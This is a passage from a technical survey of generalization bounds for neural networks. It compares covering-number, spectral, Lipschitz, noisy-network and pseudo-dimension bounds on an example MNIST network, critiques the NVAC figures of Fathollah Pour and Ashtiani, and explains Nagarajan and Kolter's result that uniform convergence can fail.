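where $n_i$ is the width of layer $i$ and $d_{i-1}$ is the effective dimension of the inputs to that layer. The effective dimension is a smoothed count of the directions in which these inputs vary appreciably. Unlike parametric interpolation, this uses the low rank of a layer's inputs directly and requires no low-rank weights. For the 88,500-weight network of the previous sections, if ten directions mattered at every layer, the sum would be 11,850. With 60,000 images the expression would be about 0.44, before constants and logarithms.

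The bound therefore has a smaller width factor, and no product of norms outside logarithms if the effective dimensions are small. But the distance between networks depends on the unknown data distribution as well as the training sample, so the unconditional theorem contains a quantity that one can't compute from the sample. A second theorem uses only the sample, but it assumes that one can estimate the important directions of the hidden layers' outputs accurately enough from the training data. Li and Xu leave open whether natural conditions on these outputs guarantee this accuracy. They suggest splitting the sample as another possible solution.

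In their experiments, larger networks had lower complexity by this measure, and training reduced the effective rank of the layers' outputs. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective rank of nearly zero. These results agree with the observation that larger networks often generalise better, which parameter-counting bounds cannot explain. But a value computed from the sample alone is an estimate rather than a guarantee until someone verifies the condition on the training data.

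### Encoding networks that stay near their initial weights

Training often changes the weights by much less than their norm. For example, a random $w$-by-$w$ matrix whose entries have variance $1/w$ has Frobenius norm about $\sqrt w$, but training may move it a much shorter distance. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (Daniely and Granot, 2019) covers networks whose weights stay close to their initial values by counting the bits needed to describe each network approximately.

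Their descriptions are random. For each input, the described output must equal the true output on average, and its variance in any fixed direction must be at most 1. If $n$ bits are enough for this, the class has approximate description length $n$. Averaging $q$ independent descriptions uses $qn$ bits and divides the variance by $q$, so an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes $n\lceil1/\varepsilon^2\rceil$ bits. As in Maurey's lemma, at least one outcome is as good as the average. For a network with one output, this gives

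$$\log_2N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,m)\le n\left\lceil\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil.$$

Daniely and Granot describe a weight matrix by picking one entry at random, favouring large entries, and recording its position and a rescaled, rounded value. For inputs of length at most 1 and a Frobenius norm of at most $\varphi$, the variance in any direction is at most $2\varphi^2+\frac14$, so about $2\varphi^2$ such entries are enough at any width. The error only has to be small in each direction separately. An error of size 1 in each of $w$ perpendicular directions is acceptable, even though its total length is $\sqrt w$. The covers behind the spectral bound had to keep the total length of the error small, which required the (2,1) norm or an extra factor of $w$.

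Descriptions also have to pass through the later layers. Multiplying by a fixed matrix preserves the average, but applying an activation function generally doesn't. For example, if the true value is 0 and the description is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, squaring the description always gives 1, although the true square is 0. Daniely and Granot therefore expand the activation function as a power series and use independent descriptions for the factors in each power, since the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. This works for the sigmoid and for a smoothed ReLU, but not for the ReLU itself.

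If each layer stays within a Frobenius distance $R$ of its initial weights, the inputs have length at most $\sqrt w$ and the spectral norms are at most a constant, the number of examples needed is of order

$$\frac{wR^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms, compared with $w^2R^2/\varepsilon^2$ from the spectral bound. For $w=1{,}000$, $R=3$ and constant accuracy, this is 9,000 instead of 9 million, while each full-width layer has a million weights. The improvement is a factor of $w$, but the logarithms grow quickly with depth. The description length contains $(\log_2w)^{L+1}$, which is about $10^{11}$ for ten layers of width 1,000. The result is therefore useful only for networks with few layers.

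Daniely and Granot show that the bound is close to optimal for a fixed depth. ReLU networks with $w$ inputs and $R^2$ hidden units can shatter on the order of $wR^2/\ln^2w$ points with margin 1, for $R\le\sqrt w$. These networks have about $wR^2$ weights, so the norm limit gives nearly the same result here as counting parameters. However, the upper and lower bounds apply to different activation functions.

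Daniely and Katzhendler (2022), in *Approximate Description Length, Covering Numbers, and VC Dimension*, show that description length and metric entropy are almost equivalent for functions with one output. If the entropy is at most $D/\varepsilon^{2-\alpha}$ for some small $\alpha>0$, the description length is of order $D$. To prove this, they take the chain of corrections from Dudley's integral, pick one at random, with small probability for the finest ones, and scale it up so that the average is right. The equivalence fails for functions with many outputs, where some classes have small covers but arbitrarily large description lengths. Description length is useful for neural networks because it makes the layers easier to combine, not because it is a better measure in general.

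### Shallow networks near their initial weights

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, use a finer measure of how far a network with one hidden layer has moved. Let $a_j$ be the weights into hidden unit $j$, $a_j^0$ their initial values, and $v_{cj}$ the weight from unit $j$ to output $c$. The path norm of the distance from initialisation is

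$$\kappa=\sum_{j}\sum_{c}|v_{cj}|\,\|a_j-a_j^0\|.$$

A unit that moves far adds little to $\kappa$ if its outgoing weights are small. For example, take 10,000 hidden units and one output, with all outgoing weights equal to 0.01. If training moves ten units by a distance of 1 and leaves the others unchanged, $\kappa$ is 0.1, while the Frobenius distance of the hidden layer times the Frobenius norm of the output layer is about 3.2.

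For inputs of length at most 1 and any activation function with slope at most 1, Lei and Xie bound the Rademacher complexity by

$$\varphi_2\sqrt{\frac{kH}m}+\kappa\,\frac{2+\sqrt5+c_w}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\varphi_2$ and $\kappa$ are limits for the whole class, and $H$ is the mean squared length of the hidden layer's output at the initial weights. The factor $c_w$ grows only like $\sqrt{\ln(wk)}$, apart from a doubly logarithmic term. In the example, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, ReLU units and initial weights of variance $1/784$, the term with $\kappa$ is about 0.006 and the other term is about 0.01. Replacing $\kappa$ with the product of Frobenius norms would raise the total from about 0.016 to 0.20.

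The effect of training thus depends only logarithmically on the width. Earlier bounds had a factor of $\sqrt w$ or, like Magen and Shamir's width-free result for a nonzero reference matrix, required smooth activation functions. But $H$ adds up the outputs of all the hidden units, so the term containing it still grows like $\sqrt w$ when $\varphi_2$ and the variance of the initial weights are held fixed. In the example, a million hidden units would raise this term to about 0.1.

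Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a constant factor. In their experiments, the bound on test error was below 1 even for networks with far more weights than training examples. The result covers only networks with one hidden layer.

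## Putting the bounds in one form and comparing how they grow

The bounds from these approaches use different distances, input scales and numbers of outputs. Shen notes that such bounds can't be compared directly in magnitude but can be converted. Most conversions require a finer cover (a smaller $\varepsilon$), which adds only a few units per weight to a bound where $\varepsilon$ is inside a logarithm, but multiplies the whole of a bound that contains a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

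To see how large these bounds are, consider a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 250 sigmoid units and 10 outputs, the baseline architecture that Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani trained on MNIST. It has $L=4$ weight layers and $P=323{,}500$ weights. Suppose $V=10$, and $s_i=2$ and $b_i=20$ in every layer, so that $b_i/s_i=10$. Suppose also that the mean squared length of the inputs is 100, as for images with 100 fully bright pixels on a black background. Let $\gamma=\varepsilon=0.1$ and $m=60{,}000$. These are round numbers, not measurements from a trained network.

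### One distance and one input scale

The pseudo-dimension and Lipschitz bounds hold in the $\ell_\infty$ distance, and the norm-based and spectral bounds hold in the $\ell_2$ distance. An $\ell_\infty$ cover is also an $\ell_2$ cover, so the $\ell_2$ covering number is at most the $\ell_\infty$ one, and the first two bounds carry over to $\ell_2$ unchanged. The same inequality holds for distances over a whole region of inputs. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses that version to compare the metric entropy of networks with that of the functions they have to approximate.

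The $\ell_\infty$ distance can be $\sqrt m$ times the $\ell_2$ distance, because the whole error can fall on a single example. Converting an $\ell_2$ bound to $\ell_\infty$ would therefore require an accuracy of $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$. This would multiply the spectral entropy by $m=60{,}000$, but add only $\frac12\ln m\approx5.5$ per weight to a parameter-counting bound. The usual choice of $\ell_2$ thus favours the spectral and norm-based bounds.

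Bartlett and colleagues sum squared errors and squared input lengths over the sample without dividing by $m$. Dividing both sums by $m$ leaves their theorem unchanged, but dividing only one would make the entropy wrong by a factor of $m$, here 60,000. With both divided, the spectral entropy is proportional to the mean squared input length, which is 100 in the example. The Lipschitz bound has no such factor because it doesn't limit the first-layer weights, so it holds for inputs of any size. The norm-based bound requires every input entry to lie in $[-1,1]$.

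The uniform covering number is the largest covering number over all sets of $m$ inputs. For images with 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, the mean squared length of the inputs in such a set can be as high as 784. But Dudley's integral only requires a cover on the observed sample, so we can use the mean squared length measured on that sample instead.

### From one output to k outputs

The pseudo-dimension, Lipschitz and norm-based theorems apply to networks with one output. To extend them to $k$ outputs, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani cover each output at accuracy $\varepsilon/\sqrt k$ and combine the covers in every possible way. The squared errors then sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$, and the entropy of the combined cover is the sum of the $k$ entropies.

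For the Lipschitz bound, this multiplies the entropy by $k$ and adds $\frac12\ln k\approx1.2$ per weight. In the example, a network with one of the ten outputs has 321,250 weights, and counting these ten times gives about 3.2 million. The norm-based bound contains $1/\varepsilon^{2L}$, so the finer accuracy multiplies the entropy by $k^L$ and the sum multiplies it by another $k$, for a total factor of $k^{L+1}=100{,}000$. The spectral and noisy-network bounds cover the whole output vector at once, so they avoid the factor $k$.

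Parameter-counting bounds can also avoid the factor $k$, because the outputs share their hidden layers. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) treats the output index $j$ as an additional input. A network with $k$ outputs is then a single real-valued function of the pair $(x,j)$, and we compare such functions on $km$ pairs instead of $m$ points.

The calculation is even simpler for the Lipschitz bound because its cover consists of complete networks, each with a choice for every first-layer unit and a grid value for every later weight. Each network approximates all ten outputs together, so we only need to count the 323,500 weights once.

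### From outputs to ramp losses

To cover the ramp losses at accuracy $\varepsilon$, we need a cover of the networks at accuracy $\gamma\varepsilon/2$. The factor of 2 comes from Bartlett and colleagues' result that the margin changes by at most twice the largest change in any output. In the example, the required accuracy falls from 0.1 to 0.005, or to 0.0016 if we cover each output separately.

This step adds $\ln(2/\gamma)\approx3$ per weight to the Lipschitz bound. It multiplies the spectral entropy by $(2/\gamma)^2=400$ and the norm-based entropy by $(2/\gamma)^{2L}\approx2.6\times10^{10}$.

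A cover that keeps every output within $\gamma\varepsilon/2$ on every example is enough, because the margin changes by at most twice the largest change in any one output. The $\ell_\infty$ bounds therefore don't need the extra accuracy of $1/\sqrt k$. For Euclidean distances, the factor 2 can be reduced to $\sqrt2$, because only two outputs determine how much the margin changes. This halves the spectral entropy. The figures below use neither of these small improvements, to stay close to the published formulas.

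For the trivial cover, the last two conversions together increase the entropy by a factor of about 36. Rounding the ramp losses directly to accuracy 0.1 gives an entropy of about 97,000. Rounding the ten outputs to accuracy 0.0016 also covers the ramp losses, but gives an entropy of about 3.5 million.

### Activations that are zero at zero

The spectral bound limits the length of each layer's output by the product of the norms below it. This works only if the activation function maps zero to zero, but the standard sigmoid maps zero to 1/2. Even with all weights zero, a layer of 250 standard sigmoids would output a vector of length $\sqrt{250}/2\approx7.9$.

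Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani therefore subtract 1/2 from the sigmoid for all the bounds. The noisy-network bound stays the same, because the only properties of the activation function it uses are its slope, the length of its range and how quickly it approaches its limits. The shift does change the class of networks slightly, so the comparison applies to networks of shifted sigmoids. A constant added to a hidden unit's output reaches the next layer multiplied by a weight, where it acts like a bias.

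Their formulas also set the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant to 1, although its slope is at most 1/4. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues doesn't require this, since it allows a different Lipschitz constant for each layer. Using 1/4 divides the spectral entropy by $4^{2L}=65{,}536$ and the norm-based entropy by $4^{L(L+1)}\approx10^{12}$, but lowers the Lipschitz entropy by only 10 percent. Setting the constant to 1 therefore greatly inflates the bounds from the two routes that multiply norms.

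### Norms measured after training

To use a trained network's own norms, Bartlett and colleagues apply their bound to a list of norm limits, as described in the first section. They round each spectral and (2,1) norm up to a multiple of $1/L$, and the inverse margin up to the next value in a list that doubles at each step. A norm at the $j$-th step gets $1/(j(j+1))$ of the failure probability $\delta$, and these shares sum to 1 over all $j$.

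For the example with $\delta=0.01$, the smaller shares raise the last term of the error bound from 0.02 to 0.08. The rounding matters more because it multiplies the main term by about 2.9, as if the entropy were eight times as large. A finer list would reduce this factor and add little to the last term.

The Lipschitz bound needs a list for only one norm, and rounding $V$ up from 10 to 20 would raise the entropy by only 5 percent. The same rounding would multiply the norm-based entropy by about a million. The pseudo-dimension and noisy-network bounds contain no weight norms, so they need no list. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani treat the norm limits as given, and the figures below also leave out any increase in entropy from lists and rounding.

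### How the bounds grow

The table compares how the converted bounds on metric entropy grow. It assumes that every hidden layer has width $w$, so $P$ is of order $Lw^2$, and that all layers have the same norms $s$ and $b$. Each column varies one quantity and holds the others fixed.

| Bound | Depth | Width | Weight norms | Accuracy | Examples | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-dimension, sigmoid | $L^4$ | $w^6$ | none | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\ln m$ | $k$ |
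| Pseudo-dimension, ReLU | $L^2$ | $w^2\ln w$ | none | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\ln m$ | $k$ |
| Lipschitz | $L^2$ | $w^2\ln w$ | $\ln V$ | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\ln m$ | $k$ |
| Norm-based | exponential in $L^2$ | none | $V^{L(L+1)}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2L}$ | none | $k^{L+1}$ |
| Spectral | $L^3s^{2L}$ | $\ln w$ | $s^{2L}(b/s)^2$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | none | none |
| Noisy network | $L\ln L$ | $w^2\ln w$ | none | $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\ln m$ | $\ln k$ |

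(Constants and some logarithmic factors are left out. The noisy-network bound also grows like $\ln(1/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the noise level.)

The spectral bound grows slowly with width only if $b/s$ is held fixed. Shen's comparison table doesn't show this dependence because it replaces the factor $\big(\sum_i(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\big)^3$ with the number of hidden units, which would be 750 in the example. The actual factor is 6,400 when every ratio is 10, and about 1.9 million if each layer has perpendicular rows of equal length. A ratio of 10 is therefore a favourable assumption for the spectral bound.

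Shen's table also includes a bound by Lin and Zhang that grows like $P^2L\,x$, where $x$ is the input length times the product of spectral norms, divided by $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this bound grows like $1/\varepsilon$, more slowly than the spectral bound. The table also lists a parameter-counting bound of order $PL\ln P\,\ln x$, which is of lower order still for $x>1$, because $x$ exceeds $\ln x$ and $P$ exceeds $\ln P$.

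### The bounds for the example network

The Lipschitz entropy is

$$10\times321{,}250\times\ln\frac{4e\,m\sqrt k\,P'\,V^L}{\gamma\varepsilon(V-1)}\approx3.2\text{ million}\times38.8\approx1.2\times10^8,$$

where $P'=321{,}250$ is the number of weights in a network with one output. (The constant is $4e$, as in Anthony and Bartlett's theorem, because two changes cancel. Sigmoid outputs span an interval of length 1 instead of 2, but the ramp loss requires twice the accuracy.)

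The spectral entropy is

$$\frac{4\times100\times\ln(2\times784^2)}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\times2^8\times\big(4\times10^{2/3}\big)^3\approx5.6\times10^7\times256\times6{,}400\approx9.2\times10^{13}.$$

The gap in the proof that Graf and colleagues corrected would multiply this by four, and the factor $\sqrt2$ mentioned above would halve it.

For the norm-based bound, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani's formula gives

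$$\ln2\times\frac k2\left(\frac{2\sqrt k}{\gamma\varepsilon}\right)^{2L}(2V)^{L(L+1)}\log_2(2\times784+2)\approx10^{50}.$$

Substituting the converted accuracy into Anthony and Bartlett's theorem for outputs in $[-1,1]$ replaces $2\sqrt k$ with $4\sqrt k$, which would make the result 256 times as large.

The pseudo-dimension bound gives no value here. A sigmoid network with one output, 321,250 weights and 751 units has $D\le5.8\times10^{16}$, and the covering bound applies only if the sample size $m$ is at least this large. At that size, the entropy for ten outputs would be about $4\times10^{18}$.

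| Bound | Metric entropy, slope set to 1 | Metric entropy, slope 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial cover of the ramp losses | $9.7\times10^4$ | $9.7\times10^4$ |
| Noisy network, $\tau=0.05$ | $9.3\times10^6$ | $9.2\times10^6$ |
| Lipschitz, outputs covered together | $1.3\times10^7$ | $1.1\times10^7$ |
| Lipschitz, outputs covered separately | $1.2\times10^8$ | $1.1\times10^8$ |
| Spectral | $9.2\times10^{13}$ | $1.4\times10^9$ |
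| Norm-based | $10^{50}$ | $9\times10^{37}$ |
| Pseudo-dimension | requires $m\ge5.8\times10^{16}$ | requires $m\ge5.8\times10^{16}$ |

All the bounds are far above the trivial cover, and even the smallest is almost 100 times too large, so none of them gives useful information about this network at 60,000 examples.

The bounds rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ greatly. The spectral entropy is more than 700,000 times the Lipschitz entropy with the slope set to 1, but only 12 times with the correct slope. The noisy-network bound is 13 times smaller than the Lipschitz bound that covers the outputs separately, but only about 1.3 times smaller than the one that covers them together.

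Small changes to the example illustrate the growth rates. These figures use slope 1 and cover the outputs separately where the table does.

- Adding a fourth hidden layer of 250 units raises the noisy-network and Lipschitz entropies by about a quarter. It multiplies the spectral entropy by 7.8 and the norm-based one by $4\times10^{18}$.
- Doubling the width of all the hidden layers roughly triples the noisy-network and Lipschitz entropies. The other two don't change if the norms stay the same, because the input is still the widest layer.
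- Doubling all the weights raises the Lipschitz entropy by 5 percent, but multiplies the spectral entropy by 256 and the norm-based one by about a million.
- Halving $\varepsilon$ raises the noisy-network and Lipschitz entropies by 2 or 3 percent. It multiplies the spectral entropy by 4 and the norm-based one by 256.

### ReLU units instead of sigmoids

The pseudo-dimension bound is far smaller for ReLU hidden units. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved a bound of order $PL\log P$ for each output. We assume the outputs are clipped to an interval of length 1, which cannot increase the pseudo-dimension.

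Their bound depends on what they call the effective depth, the average over all weights of the number of layers from that weight's layer up to the output. It lies between 1 and $L$. In the example it is 3.4, close to the maximum of 4, because most of the weights are in the first layer. The formula gives

$$D\le4+1{,}096{,}750\times17.7\approx1.9\times10^7$$

for one output, about three billion times less than for sigmoids. The covering bound still requires at least 19 million examples, over 300 times the number in the example.

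With 100 million examples, the pseudo-dimension bound applies and gives an entropy of $1.8\times10^9$ if we cover the ten outputs separately. Using the output index as an input reduces this to $2.2\times10^8$, because the pseudo-dimension for all ten outputs together is hardly larger than for one. For units cut off at 1, the Lipschitz bound with $V=10$ gives $1.5\times10^8$ if we cover the outputs separately and $1.5\times10^7$ if we cover them together. The pseudo-dimension bound is therefore 12 to 15 times as large, but it holds for any weights.

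### Pairs without a fixed order

Only the Lipschitz bound grows with $V$, so the pseudo-dimension bound is smaller when $V is large enough. For the ReLU network with 100 million examples and separately covered outputs, $V$ would have to exceed about $10^{70}$. For sigmoids, the logarithm of $V$ would have to be in the hundreds of billions. The Lipschitz bound is therefore the smaller one for any network with realistic weights.

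Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani describe the noisy-network and Lipschitz bounds as incomparable in their dependence on network size. The noisy-network bound counts all the weights once, while the Lipschitz bound counts nearly all of them $k$ times but has no noise. In the example with slope 1, the printed noisy-network formula gives a smaller entropy than the separate Lipschitz cover when the noise level is above about $10^{-112}$. To give a smaller entropy than the joint Lipschitz cover, it needs a noise level above about $5\times10^{-5}$. The first threshold is so low mostly because the separate cover counts the weights ten times.

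The norm-based and spectral bounds assume limits on different norms, and a limit on one norm gives a limit on the other only with a factor that depends on the width. If all 250 units in a layer copy the same input, the layer has $V=1$ but a spectral norm of $\sqrt{250}\approx15.8$. A single unit with 250 incoming weights of $1/\sqrt{250}$ has a spectral norm of 1 but $V\approx15.8$.

Even for a given set of norms, which bound is smaller can depend on the accuracy. Suppose the units in all three hidden layers copy one input in this way, the single output copies one hidden unit, and the activation function has slope at most 1, is zero at zero and has values in $[-1,1]$. With the same inputs as before, the norm-based bound on the entropy of the outputs is $2.5\times10^{11}$ at $\varepsilon=0.5$, well below the spectral bound of $6.9\times10^{14}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the norm-based bound is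 $9.9\times10^{16}$ and the spectral bound is $1.7\times10^{16}$. The factor $\varepsilon^{-8}$ makes the norm-based bound larger when $\varepsilon$ is small, even though this network has the smallest $V$ for which the comparison makes sense.

### Where the spectral bound overtakes the Lipschitz one

The spectral and Lipschitz bounds also have no fixed order, since one depends on the size of the weights and the other mainly on their number. If every layer has spectral norm $s$ and ratio $r=b/s$, the spectral entropy in the example is $3.6\times10^9\,s^8r^2$ with the slope set to 1. It equals the Lipschitz entropy for separate outputs when

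$$s^8r^2\approx0.035.$$

With the slope set to 1, the order of the bounds changes only if the spectral norms fall from 2 to about 0.37 for $r=10$, or to 0.66 for $r=1$, the smallest possible ratio. With the correct slope of 1/4 in both bounds, these thresholds are about 1.5 and 2.6. The order then also changes if the spectral norms stay at 2 and the ratio falls from 10 to 2.8. The example network is therefore quite close to the point where the order changes, though a slope of 1 makes it seem far away.

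As noted for the spectral bound, the norms can't be arbitrarily small if every training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$. With several outputs, the product of slopes and spectral norms, times the root-mean-square input length, must be at least $\gamma/\sqrt2$. Substituting this into the spectral formula shows that its entropy is at least

$$\frac{2L^3r^2\ln(2w^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\approx180{,}000\,r^2.$$

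For $r=10$ this is 18 million, which is more than the 11 million of the joint Lipschitz cover. Reducing the spectral norms of such networks cannot make the spectral bound smaller than the Lipschitz one unless the ratio $r$ also falls below about 8.

Increasing the width can also reverse the order, because the Lipschitz entropy grows like $w^2\ln w$, while the spectral entropy grows only like $\ln w$ if the norms stay fixed. With the slope set to 1, the two are equal when the hidden layers have about 400,000 units each. With the correct slope, they are equal at about 1,200 units, or 4,500 if the Lipschitz bound covers the outputs together. These widths assume that $b/s$ stays at 10 as the layers grow. If $b/s$ instead grows in proportion to the width, as it does for length-preserving layers, the spectral entropy also grows like $w^2\ln w$ and loses its advantage for wide networks.

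## Comparing the bounds by number on trained networks

All the covering bounds for the example network are vacuous at 60,000 images, and their metric entropies do not show directly how much more data each would need. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani therefore propose NVAC, the number of samples at which a bound would first become non-vacuous for a given trained network.

### How to compute NVAC

NVAC is the smallest number of examples $M$ at which a trained network's training ramp loss plus a bound on the gap between its training and test error is at most 1. The bound holds with probability at least 0.99 and is evaluated on $n$ copies of the network's $m$ training examples, as if all $M=mn$ examples were independent.

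For a covering bound, a short calculation gives an estimate. Write $\widehat R$ for the training ramp loss. Dudley's integral can stop at 1/2, because the constant function 1/2 lies within 1/2 of every ramp loss. With $M$ examples, the bound on test error from the first section then becomes

$$\widehat R+2\left\{4\varepsilon+\frac{12}{\sqrt M}\int_\varepsilon^{1/2}\sqrt{\ln N(\nu,\mathcal F_\gamma,M)}\,d\nu\right\}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

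1. Drop the last term. For $M=10^{10}$ and $\delta=0.01$ it is only 0.00005.

2. The metric entropy never increases as the accuracy becomes coarser, so the integrand is at most its value at $\varepsilon$. The interval is no longer than 1/2, so the second term in the braces is at most $6\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)/M}$.

3. Choose $\varepsilon=(1-\widehat R)/10$ and find the smallest $M$ with
$$6\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F_\gamma,M)}{M}}\le\varepsilon.$$
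The braces then contain at most $5\varepsilon$, and the whole bound is at most $\widehat R+10\varepsilon=1$.

If the training ramp loss is zero, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and NVAC is 3,600 times the metric entropy. Some entropies contain $\ln M$, so one must solve for $M$ by repeated substitution. For the example network of the previous section, with the sigmoid's slope set to 1, NVAC is about 43 billion examples for the noisy-network bound with $\tau=0.05$. For the Lipschitz bound, it is 640 billion if the bound covers the ten outputs separately and 61 billion if it covers them together. For the spectral bound, it is $3.3\times10^{17}$.

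Step 2 makes these numbers larger than necessary. With the full integral, NVAC would be about 25 times smaller for a parameter-counting bound, 46 times smaller for the spectral bound, and 240 times smaller for the norm-based bound with four layers. The shortcut slightly disadvantages the bounds with powers of $1/\varepsilon$, but most gaps between the bounds are far larger than this effect. Even with the full integral, NVAC for the noisy-network bound would be about 1.6 billion examples.

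### The MNIST study

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani trained fully connected sigmoid networks on 59,000 MNIST images, using stochastic gradient descent and the cross-entropy loss. Starting from the baseline architecture of the previous section, they varied the number of hidden layers from 2 to 5, and varied the width from 64 to 1,500 in networks with three hidden layers. They set the margin $\gamma$ to 0.1 and evaluated each bound using the trained network's norms.

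The noisy-network bound with $\tau=0.05$ had the smallest NVAC at every depth and width, and the Lipschitz bound came second. The norm-based bound was so much larger than the others that they left it out of their main plots. They conclude that bounds based on network size do better than bounds based on norms, including the spectral one. They attribute this mainly to the powers of $1/\varepsilon$ and the products of norms in the spectral and norm-based bounds.

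The actual difference between training and test error was below 0.02, both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.3. The networks reached this gap with 59,000 images, and none of the bounds could guarantee it even with a million times as many.

The paper overstates the size of its networks. It gives $5\times10^9$ weights for the network with three hidden layers of 1,500 units, but the correct number is

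$$784\times1{,}500+2\times1{,}500^2+1{,}500\times10\approx5.7\text{ million}.$$

That is about 96 weights per training image, not 85,000. Another passage mentions "millions of parameters" and gives $3\times10^9$, which is probably a misprint for the 2.8 million weights of the network of width 1,000. Fathollah Pour's thesis repeats both figures two months later. The mistake seems to affect only the text, since the plotted NVACs for the baseline network lie roughly between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$, which fits the correct number of weights.

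The ranking of the pseudo-dimension bound is a bigger problem. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani write that this bound performs better than the spectral bound for the network of width 1,500. We can check this with their formulas and reported norms. The norms contribute a factor of $(2V)^{20}$, about $10^{53}$, to the norm-based entropy of this network, so $V$ must be about 220. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a mean squared input length of 100, the formulas give the following values.

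| Bound, network of width 1,500 | NVAC |
|---|---|
| Noisy network, $\tau=0.05$ | $9\times10^{11}$ |
| Lipschitz, outputs covered together | $1.4\times10^{12}$ |
| Lipschitz, outputs covered separately | $1.4\times10^{13}$ |
| Spectral, slope set to 1 | between $2\times10^{20}$ and $10^{28}$ |
| Spectral, slope 1/4 | at most $2\times10^{23}$ |
| Pseudo-dimension | $5\times10^{26}$ |
| Norm-based, slope set to 1 | $3\times10^{80}$ |

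The spectral bound is given as a range because the paper puts the contribution of the "product of norms" at about $10^9$ without making clear whether this includes the (2,1) norms. If it does, NVAC is about $2\times10^{20}$, far below the value for the pseudo-dimension. If it is only the product of the squared spectral norms, the (2,1) norms add a factor between 64 and 52 million, and the pseudo-dimension bound is better only if this factor exceeds about two million.

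With the sigmoid's correct slope of 1/4, the spectral bound has a smaller NVAC than the pseudo-dimension bound at width 1,500, whatever the (2,1) norms are. The published order, in which the spectral bound has the larger NVAC, therefore depends on setting the slope to 1. That order is more plausible for deep networks. The plot of NVAC against depth extends to $10^{33}$, but the pseudo-dimension formula gives only $2\times10^{23}$ for five hidden layers, so the highest values presumably belong to the spectral bound.

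The top two places in the ranking are more secure, but the gap between them depends mostly on how one treats the ten outputs. Covering the outputs together reduces the noisy-network bound's advantage over the Lipschitz bound from a factor of 16 to 1.6.

The noise level of $10^{-240}$ is also hard to reproduce. With $V=220$, the formulas for the baseline network give a smaller NVAC for the noisy-network bound only when the noise exceeds about $10^{-188}$. A threshold of $10^{-240}$ would require $V\approx58{,}000$, which means an average absolute weight of more than 230 into at least one unit. Both thresholds are negligible in practice, so the conclusion about tiny amounts of noise still holds against the Lipschitz bound they used.

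### What happens to the norms when the sample grows

Copying the training set changes neither the network nor its norms. NVAC is therefore an accurate forecast only if a network trained on $M$ different examples would have the same norms and training loss as the one trained on $m$.

Experiments contradict this assumption. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) found that weight norms grow with the number of training examples, which can even make norm-based bounds increase. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), concludes that many published bounds can fail to reflect that networks perform better with more training data. It also tests a possible explanation, that networks have large margins only near their training examples, but finds no strong evidence for it.

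Even slow growth in the norms matters when a bound multiplies them. Suppose each doubling of the sample raises every spectral norm in the example network by 4.4 percent, while the margins and the ratios $b_i/s_i$ stay fixed. With four layers, the spectral entropy then grows like $\sqrt M$, and the number of examples needed rises from $3.3\times10^{17}$ to $1.8\times10^{30}$. If every norm grows by 9 percent per doubling, the entropy grows as fast as $M$, and the bound is vacuous at every sample size.

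By contrast, raising $V$ from 10 to 100 increases the NVAC of the Lipschitz bound by only 13 percent, and the pseudo-dimension and noisy-network bounds don't change. Copying the sample thus favours the norm-based and spectral bounds, but their NVACs are still much larger than those of the Lipschitz and noisy-network bounds. A fairer test would be to train networks on samples of several sizes and extrapolate from the norms measured at each size.

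### Nagarajan and Kolter's impossibility result

Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that uniform convergence itself can fail. A linear classifier illustrates this. Each input consists of one signal coordinate $ya$, where the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$, and a vector $z$ of $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance $1/D$. $z$ carries no information about the label, and its length is close to 1. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which gives the weight vector $\sum_iy_ix_i$. Let $a^2=1/(2m)$, with $m=1{,}000$ and $D=100{,}000$.

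1. On a new example, the output times the label is $ma^2=1/2$ plus a random term with standard deviation $\sqrt{m/D}=0.1$. The classifier is therefore wrong on only about one new example in three million.

2. On a training example, the example's own noise vector adds about 1, so the output times the label is about 1.5.

3. Now reverse the sign of $z_i$ in any subset of the training examples. The altered sample is exactly as likely as the original one, and a classifier trained on it does just as well on new examples.

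4. On the original versions of the altered examples, however, the output times the label is about $1/2-1=-1/2$. The new classifier gets exactly these examples wrong.

If we reverse all the noise vectors, we get a classifier with almost no test error that is wrong on the whole original sample. Any bound on the gap that holds for every classifier training might produce must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1. Leaving out unusual samples does not help, because any set of samples with 99 percent probability still contains most of those with reversed noise.

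The classifiers can fail on any chosen subset, so their Rademacher complexity is also close to 1/2, and even the exact covering number would give a vacuous bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter study certain overparameterised linear classifiers and neural networks trained by gradient descent. In their settings, the learned classifiers have a test error below some small $\eta$. They prove that two-sided uniform convergence, which limits the gap between training and test error in both directions, cannot bound this gap by less than $1-\eta$. This holds even if the class contains only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs.

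The result does not show that uniform convergence fails for every network or dataset. In the linear example, the signal strength depends on $m$. If we keep $a$ fixed and increase $m$, $ma^2$ eventually exceeds 1, and the classifier also gets the altered examples right. The result also does not rule out other kinds of guarantee, such as bounds based on how little the output of training changes when one example is replaced.

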